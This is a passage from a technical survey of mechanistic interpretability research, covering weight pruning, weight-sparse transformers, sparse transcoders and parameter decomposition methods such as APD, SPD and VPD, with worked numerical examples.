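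At 15% density, deleting so many weights at once does not appear to have done much more harm than their separate scores suggest. Each of the roughly 282 million removed weights had an effectiveness below 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, so their scores add up to at most 0.23 nats, and the measured loss rose by 0.07 nats. This check is rough because effectiveness estimates KL divergence, while the curve shows loss. Some of the removed weights were harmful, and removing them offsets part of the rise in loss, so the pruned model's predictions may have moved further from the original's than 0.07 nats implies.

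The transcoder correction may also make the curve look better than it should. It passes through without a score, so if it also stays in place during pruning, the pruned model keeps a part of the MLP layer's output that none of its remaining weights account for.

The 1% row is discouraging because the rewritten model no longer works properly at that density, even though it has about as many weights as the original has parameters. At 15%, it still works fairly well, but reading the whole circuit would mean going through 50 million connections, when the original model has only one layer and 2.9 million parameters.

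### Counting the helpful weights

A better score might lead to a sparser model. Helpfulness is the obvious candidate. Turner and colleagues measured it for a random sample of 7,765 weights to estimate how sparse the model could become under an ideal ranking.

The average effect was positive for 47.6% of the sampled weights. Another 12.7% were dead, meaning they had no effect, and the rest, just under 40%, were harmful on average. Many of these averages are too close to zero to be sure of their sign, but tens of percent of the sampled weights have a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. A model that kept every helpful weight would therefore have at least tens of millions of weights.

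Most helpful weights contribute very little, so many can be removed. Turner and colleagues ranked the sampled weights by helpfulness and found that preserving 90% of the total positive helpfulness took 2.43% of all weights, while preserving 99% took 13.6%. In the full model, that would be about 8 million and 45 million weights. Even 8 million is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model, though that might be acceptable if every weight were easy to interpret.

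The 2.43% estimate is uncertain, though, because it depends on about 189 of the sampled weights. When a few large values make up most of a total, a different sample can give a noticeably different estimate.

Keeping only 90% of the helpfulness could also make the model noticeably worse. The positive values in the sample add up to 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ nats and the negative ones to 1.12 × 10⁻⁵. If the sample is representative, the whole model has about 6.1 nats of help and 0.5 nats of harm. These totals are plausible for a model that does 4.94 nats better than uniform guessing. If the effects added up, losing a tenth of the help would raise the loss by about 0.6 nats. Losing a hundredth, at 13.6% density, would raise it by about 0.06 nats, which is close to the 0.07-nat increase from pruning by effectiveness at 15%.

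On these figures, pruning with a perfect measure of how much each weight helps would leave a model about as dense as pruning by effectiveness does. The model could still predict better, because the harmful weights would also be gone, improving its predictions by up to another 0.5 nats on the same assumption. Arora and colleagues saw that kind of improvement in the toy network. But the assumption is doubtful, because every measurement comes from removing one weight from an otherwise intact model and so doesn't capture redundancy among helpful weights or overlap among harmful ones.

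### Why the units may matter more than the score

Turner and colleagues conclude that a better score is unlikely to make the model much sparser. They suspect that the choice of units limits sparsity, because the same computation can need many connections when described in one set of units and very few in another.

If each of 100 tokens that end words promotes each of 100 tokens that begin words by the same amount, describing this token by token takes 10,000 weights. All of them are helpful, so an accurate score would not remove any. With an added unit that represents "a word has just ended", 200 weights are enough, 100 into the unit and 100 out of it. Turner and colleagues suggest that the transformer may group its tokens this way, by language or by part of speech. Their rewritten model has no units for such groups on the direct path from tokens to logits, so it needs a separate weight for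 each pair.

The transcoder and the attention heads may add to the problem. Some of the transcoder's features respond to several unrelated things, and each of the four heads probably has several functions. A single weight into one of these features or heads can then help one function and harm another, and a researcher can't keep only the helpful part.

This explanation fits the numbers, but Turner and colleagues did not test it by trying a second set of units. The model's knowledge of which token follows which may still consist of millions of small facts. Researchers also disagree about where to look for better units. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a recent claim by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire that most neurons in large language models already represent one central concept each. If so, transcoder features may be unnecessary in such models,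 but the claim may not hold for a one-layer network with 1,024 neurons.

Turner and colleagues offer a way to recognise better units. With the right units, the great majority of weights would be ineffective or harmful, and the few that remained would be enough to run the model. In a network this small, their effectiveness and helpfulness scores could be used to test for this. In the largest language models, those scores take too much compute for any family of weights except those into logits, so a search there would have to rely on substitutes that need less compute, such as ERA and TWERA.

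## Training for few connections

At 15% density, the pruned one-layer model still had 50 million virtual weights, and nothing in its training had encouraged it to use fewer. An alternative is to limit the model's connections during training, so that it has to learn to work with few of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero.

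### Keeping only the largest weights

The models are GPT-2-style transformers trained to predict Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. After each optimiser step, the training program sets all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. Training starts with all the weights, and the fraction kept falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

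Suppose a matrix has four entries and the program keeps the two largest in magnitude. If an update leaves the entries at 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the program sets the last two to zero. Those two still receive gradients, so they can become nonzero again, but only if a single later update makes one of them larger in magnitude than the smallest kept entry.

This is magnitude pruning, the rule that Le Cun, Denker and Solla criticised in 1989. It is less risky here because training continues after each cut and can shift the network's computation to the remaining weights. Gao and colleagues also tried hard concrete switches on the weights in a toy language task, but these gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

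With so few weights, a neuron can read from and write to only a few of the residual stream's dimensions, or channels. Spreading a concept over many channels uses more weights, so training tends to confine it to a few. Researchers can then study the model's own neurons and channels without fitting a transcoder first.

Two additions help. At each point in the network, only the largest quarter of the activations stay nonzero. A separate table records how likely each of the vocabulary's 2,048 tokens is to follow any given token, and adds this directly to the logits. The table is dense, with 4.2 million entries, but easy to interpret. It does much of what the direct weights from tokens to logits do in the one-layer model, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

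### Circuits for twenty tasks

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks to measure how readable the models are. In each, a model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python. One task is to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to continue with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

For each task, they trained on/off switches on the model's nodes to find the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss of 0.15 nats, which is the loss of a circuit that always gives the right token a probability of 86%. A node is a neuron, a single dimension of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a residual channel that a layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A node that is switched off outputs its mean over the pretraining data. They tuned the search over 256 runs for each combination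 of model and task. The search found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by a gradient score did. They also rescaled each finished circuit's logits, but say they are unsure whether this is justified.

Gao and colleagues preferred means to matched contrasts because contrasts gave smaller but less complete circuits. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching from one to the other would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name to the final position.

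Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining loss and found that the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges. Some of this gap comes from how they count edges. Their search removes only nodes, and they count every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes as an edge. If ten channels and ten neurons survive in a dense MLP layer, the circuit gets 100 edges between them, whether or not those edges are useful. In a sparse layer, most of those weights would be zero. A search that could also remove single edges might shrink the dense circuits considerably, and they list pruning edges directly as an improvement to make.

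They also tested whether the circuits were necessary by ablating only the circuit's nodes. This severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model could not fully replace the circuit. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the size comparison on three tasks in simple English. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori also raised doubts about whether the pruned circuits work the way the full models do.

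Sparsity makes the models worse at prediction. In a model of fixed size, cutting the number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but a higher pretraining loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant reduced both circuit size and loss, because those weights could go in more places. Training on more data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units designed for this, and about 60 trillion in all its other units. Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they do not expect the method ever to produce a frontier model. The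 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists both limits.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which is small enough to describe in full. It handles the tokens `("` and `('`, which open a string inside a function call.

In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both `("` and `('`, so it detects an opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so it distinguishes the two types. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Its query at the final position is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the final position. There, a positive value promotes a double quotation mark and a negative value promotes a single one.

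For example, suppose the opening mark gets an attention score of 8 and 50 other tokens each get zero. The softmax then gives the opening mark e⁸/(e⁸ + 50), or 98%, of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for any other token, the head outputs 0.98 for a double mark and −0.98 for a single one.

Gao and colleagues checked parts of this account on text outside the task. Holding the query constant across all the pretraining data raised the loss by only 0.000026 nats per token. Some nodes, but not all, had the same meaning throughout that data.

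The two neurons, the key and the value have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could have found the circuit by following edges, without first choosing a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also starts without a chosen task, and looks for an explanation of each nonzero weight without reference to any particular behaviour.

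### Counting brackets

Another task is to decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. The token `[` sends a signal to an attention head in the model's early layers. This head's query is nearly zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to every token. Its output is therefore the average of the signal over the whole context, which is higher when there are more open brackets.

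A second head applies a threshold to the average. It uses the average as its query and has an attention sink, a learned constant in the softmax denominator that absorbs attention when no token scores highly. The head promotes two closing brackets only when the average is high enough to outweigh the sink.

An average is an unreliable way to count. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, a nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.2 after 10 tokens and 0.05 after 40. A flat list with one open bracket has an average of 0.1 after 10 tokens, so no threshold can classify all three correctly.

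Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would close long nested lists with only one bracket. The unpruned model did so, and was more likely to fail when the averaged signal was weaker. They also produced the opposite error by putting unmatched open brackets in a code comment before a flat list, which raised the average and made the model close the list twice.

These predictions are good evidence for the circuit because they concern unusual inputs and hold in the full model. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests they might average too. This evidence is weaker because other ways of counting could also fail on long lists.

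Describing this circuit took more manual work. Gao and colleagues removed an attention layer that duplicated the first head's function and a final MLP layer that strengthened the answer, then scaled up two signals to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition if the removed parts are not redundant. The six channels in their description have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. Following edges without a task in mind would therefore probably not have revealed this circuit.

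Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits. The third keeps track of whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns its value. When the name appears again, a second head finds the matching copy and retrieves the type from there. They describe this circuit as only partly disentangled. They chose all three tasks because the circuits seemed simple, so the circuits for the other 17 tasks may be harder to explain.

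### Bridges to dense models

A circuit in a sparse model does not show how a separately trained dense model does the same task. Gao and colleagues therefore trained some sparse models together with bridges to an existing dense model. Before each attention and MLP layer, an encoder converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts it back. Both are linear maps, except that the encoder keeps only the largest values.

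Training adds three terms to the usual prediction loss. The first penalises errors in converting activations between the dense and sparse models, in either direction. The second uses runs that start in the dense model, convert the activations at some layer and finish in the sparse model. It penalises the KL divergence between the output of these runs and the dense model's own output. The third does the same for runs that start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one. A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP layers in total, so there are 256 ways to choose which model runs each one. Training covers only the combinations that switch models once.

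In one experiment, Gao and colleagues chose a channel that represents quote type in the sparse model's circuit. They gave the models a string with a double quotation mark, calculated how the channel would differ for a single quotation mark, and used the bridge to add the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of predicting a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second experiment concerned whether a line of code should end with a colon, as after `while True`, or with a new line, as after `return True`. Changing the relevant channel moved the dense model's prediction in the right direction, but less strongly.

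Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They changed two hand-picked channels, on two tasks, in one small dense model. The experiments show that the sparse model can be used to find directions that affect the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model normally computes the answer along the same path.

One proposed use is to train a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would need much less computation than covering everything a frontier model can do, but nobody yet knows whether the bridges would work on behaviour that complicated.

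### Making a finished model sparse

Other researchers have tried to get sparse connections without training a model from scratch. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix *W* with the product of two sparse matrices, *A* and *B*. They choose these to

minimise E‖*hW* − *hAB*‖²,

where *h* is the input that the matrix receives on real text, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries in *A* and *B*. Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few others. Like a unit for "a word has just ended" in the one-layer model, one of these units can replace many separate weights.

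Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small with sparse decompositions and compared the result with a weight-sparse model that they trained from scratch. Both had 26.77 million nonzero weights in these layers. The decomposed model's loss was 3.90 nats at first and 3.44 after they fine-tuned its nonzero entries, compared with 3.45 for the model trained from scratch. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens, not counting the text GPT-2 had already been trained on, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

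On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were similar in size and quality. On IOI and docstring completion, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch hardly hurt its performance, or even improved it, so those circuits failed the necessity test. These results are a useful warning about the approach, but they don't closely replicate the OpenAI experiment. About 68% of the weights were zero, far fewer than in the sparsest OpenAI models, and Yan and colleagues did not limit the number of nonzero activations.

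The degree of sparsity can affect what researchers conclude. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) tests this with models at five levels of sparsity and three random seeds.

Training can also reduce the number of connections in attention patterns. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues training a finished model so that each token attends to very few others, while holding the loss close to a target. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo, an openly released language model, kept 0.44% while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. In a passage of 1,000 tokens, a head has about 500,000 possible edges, so 0.22% would be roughly one per token. However, these edges link positions in a particular input, and the weights that determine them can remain dense.

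### Transcoders with few connections

Drori has also tried to limit the virtual weights between transcoder features, using Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model, and cross-layer transcoders, the kind that Ameisen and colleagues fitted to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A cross-layer feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later layer. For the attention layers, Drori used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but learn to reproduce their own input from a few active features.

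Each virtual weight *V*ᵢⱼ gets a switch *M*ᵢⱼ, which is either 0 or 1. Leaving out some details, the activation of a later feature *j* is

*a*ⱼ = σ(Σᵢ *M*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ),

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of an earlier feature and σ is the activation function. The switches are the same for every input, so two features are either always connected or never connected.

Each training step runs the transcoders in two modes. In the ordinary mode, features read from the original model's activations. In the sparse mode, they receive their input from earlier features through the masked virtual weights. The loss is a weighted sum of four terms,

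loss = α₁*L*(ordinary) + α₂*L*(sparse) + α₃*L*(faithful) + α₄*L*(mask).

The first two terms measure how well each mode reproduces the original activations. The third is meant to keep the sparse mode true to the original model's computation, and the last penalises open switches. Without the ordinary mode, errors in early layers would corrupt the input to later ones and make training unstable.

Training a transcoder to have few connections, unlike pruning a finished one, lets the features and their connections adapt to each other. Training can also remove connections between features that never occur together, which eliminates one source of large but useless virtual weights.

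Reconstruction error fell as Drori allowed more connections, but it remained high. Beyond a certain point, extra connections stopped helping because errors still built up from layer to layer. Many features were dead, meaning they never fired in about a million tokens of test text. Standard transcoders with the same training setup also had many dead features, so sparse connections were not the only cause, but there were more dead features with sparse connections.

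The living features often made sense. One responded to capitalised words after "of", but it had 169 incoming connections. Drori doubted that these features gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary transcoder would, and expected obvious gains only if each feature had fewer than about 20 connections. The sparse model also takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it does not explain how they arise.

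The choice of units may again be part of the problem. If a later feature responds to animals in general, but the transcoder has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats, the later feature needs a connection from each of them. With a single "animal" feature, it would need only one. Memory is another obstacle, since every virtual weight needs its own switch. Drori suggests considering only about 1,000 candidate connections per feature, chosen by how often the features occur together, but did not test this.

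### Measuring sparsity between dictionaries

Counting connections ignores how much each one matters. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that accounts for this for a pair of sparse autoencoders at different points in a model. The method uses integrated gradients to rank the connections between the two sets of features. It then keeps only the strongest *n*, recomputes each later feature from the earlier ones still connected to it, and measures the KL divergence from the full model's output.

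Repeating this for many values of *n* gives a curve, and the absolute score is the area under it, so lower is better. If the divergence falls linearly from 1 nat to zero, the area is 500 when the fall takes 1,000 connections and 100 when it takes 200. Because the comparison is with the full model, poor reconstruction also raises the score. A relative score divides the area by the number of possible connections.

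Fillingham and colleagues used the score to test staircase autoencoders, which they designed. Each layer's autoencoder contains all the features of the earlier ones plus a new set, so the same feature can represent information that passes through several layers unchanged. They ran the test on a 216,000-parameter transformer trained on Shakespeare. The table compares staircase autoencoders with standard ones across each whole transformer block. The connection counts follow from the autoencoders' widths.

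| Block | Possible connections, compared with standard | Absolute score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 times as many | 7% lower | 53% lower |
| Second | 6 times as many | 65% higher | 73% lower |
| Third | 12 times as many | 107% higher | 83% lower |
| Fourth | 20 times as many | 126% higher | 89% lower |

In the fourth block, the staircase design's absolute score is more than twice as high, which is worse. The relative score divides this by the number of possible connections, which is 20 times as large, so the design appears to improve by 89%. Over all four blocks, the relative score improved by 63% and the absolute score got 29% worse. Fillingham and colleagues consider the relative score fairer, although they acknowledge that adding inactive features can improve it. The absolute score seems more useful for reading a circuit, because the reader has to follow the connections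 that are actually there.

The design looks better across the MLP part of each block alone, where the absolute score improved by 19% in total. In GPT-2 Small, the relative score improved by 38.7%, but this doesn't establish whether the circuits need fewer connections. In a blind comparison of 1,000 staircase and 1,000 standard features, people found the two types about equally interpretable.

Fillingham and colleagues also tested Jacobian autoencoders, which add a training penalty on the derivatives of later features with respect to earlier ones. These improved the total score across MLP layers by 8.5%, with better results in the middle layers and worse ones in the first and last. The derivatives describe only the effects of small changes on the current input, so unlike Drori's switches, the penalty does not force a pair of features to stay unconnected on other inputs.

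### Why cross-layer transcoders may skip steps

A replacement for part of a model can be sparse and accurate and still work differently from the original. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) gives the example of sorting, since many different algorithms produce the same sorted list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the usual training objective rewards cross-layer transcoders for misrepresenting a computation with several steps as a single step.

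The argument starts from a hand-built network with two layers that computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1), ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1).

The second layer adds up their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies another ReLU. If both XORs are true, the sum is 2 and the answer is 1. Otherwise the answer is 0.

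A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table, recognising combinations of inputs and writing the final answer directly. In the real network, removing the second-layer neuron destroys the answer. Transcoders that write only to their own layer kept the two steps separate.

Training favours the shortcut because the sparsity penalty mainly penalises active features, so an active feature can write to more layers with little added penalty. Some versions also penalise the length of a feature's writing vectors, but they measure the length of all its vectors joined together. One feature with nine vectors of length 1 has a joint length of √9 = 3, while nine separate features with one such vector each have a total of 9.

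Real models show signs of the same tendency. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders with a similar training setup had roughly equal numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the output came from the first two layers, while the per-layer transcoders' contribution grew steadily with depth. The Gemma comparison is less controlled because the transcoders came from two different groups.

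The two kinds of transcoder also gave different explanations of how Gemma predicts the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. The cross-layer version suggested simple memorisation. The per-layer version included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead. In an invented licence, suppressing the same features shifted its predictions towards "-ing" forms of other verbs, such as "publishing" and "printing". This suggests that the cross-layer version left out a step that matters. However, the correct circuit is unknown, and the per-layer version may include steps that the model does not use.

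Some researchers question whether skipping a step matters if the answer is right, especially in the toy network, where a single layer can compute the same function. They care about an unfaithful circuit only when it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. A lookup version of the toy network shows how this can happen. It adds up the outputs of four neurons, such as ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3), one for each combination of inputs that makes the answer true. It agrees with the two-layer network on all 16 inputs, but not when *a* = 2, *b* = −1, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1. There, the first neuron of the two-layer network outputs 2, the others output 0, and the answer is 1. All four neurons of the lookup version output 0, so its answer is 0.

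Letting features write to several layers is also useful because successive layers sometimes strengthen the same feature. A cross-layer transcoder can show this as one feature instead of a chain of copies. To tell repeated strengthening apart from a real sequence of steps, researchers can block what the first layer passes to the second. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce each other, and fail if the second layer transforms what it receives.

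One proposed remedy is to penalise the writing vectors for each layer separately, so that nine vectors would add 9 to the penalty whether they belonged to one feature or to nine. An informal attempt with Qwen 3 models changed the spread of active features across layers very little. Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers. This would also reduce the compute needed for training, but it would still allow shortcuts within that range.

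The incentive to skip steps may be stronger in sparsely connected transcoders, because skipping a step uses fewer connections as well as fewer features. Drori's ordinary mode would not necessarily prevent skipping, since a feature that reads the original model's activations can still write an answer straight to a later layer.

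## Splitting the weights themselves into separable parts

Weight-sparse training produces a new model, and a transcoder replaces part of the old one with a different kind of layer. Researchers can also leave the trained weights alone and look for a better way to divide them up. Their motivation is that a network can look dense merely because of the units used to describe it, which is the explanation Turner and colleagues gave for the density of their one-layer model.

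### One matrix in two sets of units

A layer with inputs *a* and *b* and outputs 2*a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b* has a weight matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). All four weights matter because setting any one to zero changes the output on most inputs.

We can also describe the same layer by the sum *s* = *a* + *b* and the difference *d* = *a* − *b*. The two outputs add up to 3*a* + 3*b* = 3*s* and differ by *a* − *b* = *d*. In these units the rows of the matrix are (3, 0) and (0, 1), so the layer has two connections instead of four. It still computes the same thing, but someone who prunes in the original units has to keep all four weights.

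Such units always exist for a single matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) makes any matrix diagonal by choosing one set of perpendicular directions for its input and another for its output. But units that make one matrix diagonal may not do the same for the rest of the network. Suppose the next layer leaves *a* unchanged and multiplies *b* by 3. That layer is diagonal in the original units, but in sums and differences its rows are (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Nonlinear functions can also mix the units. If *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, the sum is 0 and the difference is 2. A ReLU on *a* and *b* changes *b* to 0, which makes the sum and the difference both 1, so an input that was purely a difference becomes a mixture.

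### Choosing directions by their effect on later layers

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was an early attempt to find good units for a whole network. The method starts with the principal components of each layer, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. It drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the others to equal variance. It then works backwards from the output. For every data point, it computes the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to the current layer's directions. It stacks these Jacobians, applies SVD to the stack, and drops the directions that have no effect on the next layer.

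For one data point, SVD gives the sparsest possible interactions, as in the small matrix. Over a dataset, the Jacobians differ between inputs, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe their choice as a guess at the best compromise.

They compared the method with principal components alone by deleting the weakest interactions until performance suffered. In small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, the new directions needed fewer interactions across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP layer in only three. In small image classifiers, the new directions always needed fewer. In one of these classifiers, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough, and a single direction in each layer separated animals from vehicles. Setting the activation along that direction to the average for the image's true category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good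 evidence that the classifier uses it.

On GPT-2 Small, the new directions had only a slight and noisy advantage. With either set of directions, 80% to 95% of a layer's interactions could be removed before the loss rose by 0.1 nats. The new directions were also hard to interpret, apart from a few that tracked position in the text. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method does not work on language models in its current form. They suspect the cause is its assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. A change of basis cannot separate three features that share two dimensions, because it gives at most two directions for them.

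### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition avoids this limit by dividing the weights instead of rotating the activations. If θ stands for all of a network's weights, the aim is to write

θ = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*_C,

where each component *P* has the same shape as θ, although most of its entries may be zero. There can be more components than a layer has dimensions. A component is unnecessary on an input if removing it leaves the output unchanged, and a good decomposition leaves few necessary components on any one input.

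For example, the matrix *W* of the three-feature triangle has one column for each feature. We can split *W* into a sum of three components, each with one of these columns and zeros elsewhere. On the input (1, 0, 0), removing the components for features 2 and 3 changes the values before the ReLU from (1, −0.5, −0.5) to (1, 0, 0), but the output is (1, 0, 0) either way. On (1, 1, 0), removing the component for feature 3 doesn't change the output. So each component is needed exactly when its feature is active. SVD could not produce these three components, because *W* has rank two and so has only two singular components.

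However, interference remains after the decomposition. On the input (1, 1, 0), the two necessary components still overlap, so the decomposition also captures the network's mistakes.

### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained components of this kind with a method called Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It has three losses:

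- *L*(sum) is the mean squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
- *L*(minimal) is the difference between the original output and the output of a network that contains only the *k* most important components for that input.
- *L*(simple) is the sum of |λ|^*p* over the singular values λ of the active components' matrices, with *p* between 0 and 1. It penalises components that take up more ranks or layers than they need.

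The papers on parameter decomposition call *L*(sum) a faithfulness loss. It is stricter than comparing outputs, because different weights can produce the same output.

Braun and colleagues chose the top *k* components by estimating each one's importance from the gradient of the outputs with respect to the weights. They fixed the total number of active components across a batch of inputs, so some inputs could use more than others.

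The tests of APD used toy networks whose correct decomposition was known. One stored 5 features in 2 dimensions and another stored 40 in 10. The learned components pointed in almost the same directions as the true columns, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, but were only 89% and 94% as long. A harder network had to compute *x* + ReLU(*x*) separately for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the functions had to share neurons. APD found a component for each function.

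Braun and colleagues then removed half of the components at random. The error rose a great deal when the removed components included those for the active inputs, and hardly rose otherwise. The separation was imperfect because some components also helped compute the output for a second input.

APD was impractical beyond toy models. Every component can be as large as the network, so in the worst case memory grows with the square of the number of parameters. The results depended heavily on the training settings, and nobody knows the right *k* in advance for a real model. The gradient scores were only a first-order estimate of the effect of ablation, and they had the same weaknesses as in circuit discovery.

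### Replacing attribution with random removal

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all of these problems in a method known as SPD. To save memory, they split each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one,

*W* ≈ Σ_c *U*_c *V*_cᵀ.

A subcomponent reads from the activations along *V* and writes along *U*. A 768 by 3,072 weight matrix has about 2.4 million entries, while each of its subcomponents takes 3,840 numbers to specify. SPD needs no simplicity loss because its subcomponents have rank one, which is already as simple as a nonzero matrix can be.

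SPD also has no *k*. For each subcomponent, a tiny neural network predicts a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 from the strength with which the subcomponent reads the current activations. At every training step, the program draws a random number *r* between 0 and 1 and multiplies the subcomponent by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*.

An importance of 1 keeps the subcomponent intact, while an importance of 0 allows any strength from nothing to full. The total loss is

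*L*(sum) + β₁*L*(random) + β₂*L*(one layer) + β₃Σ*g*^*p*.

*L*(random) compares the original output with the output under these random masks. *L*(one layer) does the same with masks in one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy. The last term pushes every importance towards zero.

This replaces an estimate of what removal would do with actual removals. Suppose a subcomponent adds *c* to an output and the loss is the squared error. The mask lies evenly between *g* and 1, so the average error is *c*²(1 − *g*)²/3. If the penalty is β*g*, the total is smallest at

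*g* = 1 − 3β/(2*c*²),

or at zero where this is negative. With β = 0.02, a subcomponent that contributes 1 gets an importance of 0.97, and one that contributes 0.1 gets zero. No gradient through a saturated softmax can hide a large effect, because the masked network runs with the subcomponent partly gone and its output shows the damage.

Random masks also test combinations of subcomponents. If two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to the same output, removing both changes nothing, so a test that deletes all the supposedly unnecessary parts together could discard them. Under separate random masks they rarely cancel, and the resulting average squared error of 1.5 pushes training toward marking both as important.

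On the two superposition networks, SPD's subcomponents had a cosine similarity of 1.000 to the true columns and were 99% to 101% as long. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, which passes the activations through unchanged, between the two halves of the network. For the version with 5 features and 2 dimensions, the correct decomposition has five subcomponents for the features and two for the identity matrix, and SPD produced these seven. APD failed on this network.

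SPD also corrected an earlier result. In the network with 50 neurons, APD had split the MLP's output matrix into about 100 parts, one for each function. SPD produced 50 subcomponents that were nearly all active together, which suggests that the matrix is a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's split to a badly chosen *k*. The individual directions of the 50 subcomponents mean little because many other sets of 50 would add up to the same matrix. Someone still has to group the subcomponents that belong together, which was easy here only because the correct groups were known.

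### A language model under adversarial removal

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to a small but complete language model. The team, led from Goodfire, calls its version adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. VPD's main addition is a search for the most damaging masks. The program uses gradient ascent to adjust the masks within the permitted range, between *g* and 1, to push the output as far as possible from the original.

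Random masks can miss damage that an adversarial search finds. Suppose 10,000 subcomponents all have zero importance, and half of them add 0.01 to an output while the other half subtract 0.01. Under random masks their contributions mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.3. An adversarial search can remove all the subcomponents that subtract, which moves the output by 50.

Two of VPD's five loss terms measure the KL divergence from the original output under random and adversarial masks, and a third penalises importance, as in SPD. A fourth penalises the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The program treats this difference as an extra subcomponent with an importance of zero, so the full set always adds up exactly to the original weights.

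The fifth term discourages subcomponents from combining several mechanisms. Two mechanisms that operate on different texts can sometimes sum to a single rank-one matrix, and the importance penalty doesn't favor separating them. VPD therefore multiplies each importance term by log₂(1 + *n*), where *n* is the sum of that subcomponent's importance terms over the batch. For one subcomponent fully active at 200 positions, the penalty before averaging is 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530. For two subcomponents fully active at 100 positions each, the penalties together come to about 1,332. Bushnaq and colleagues still saw signs that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations.

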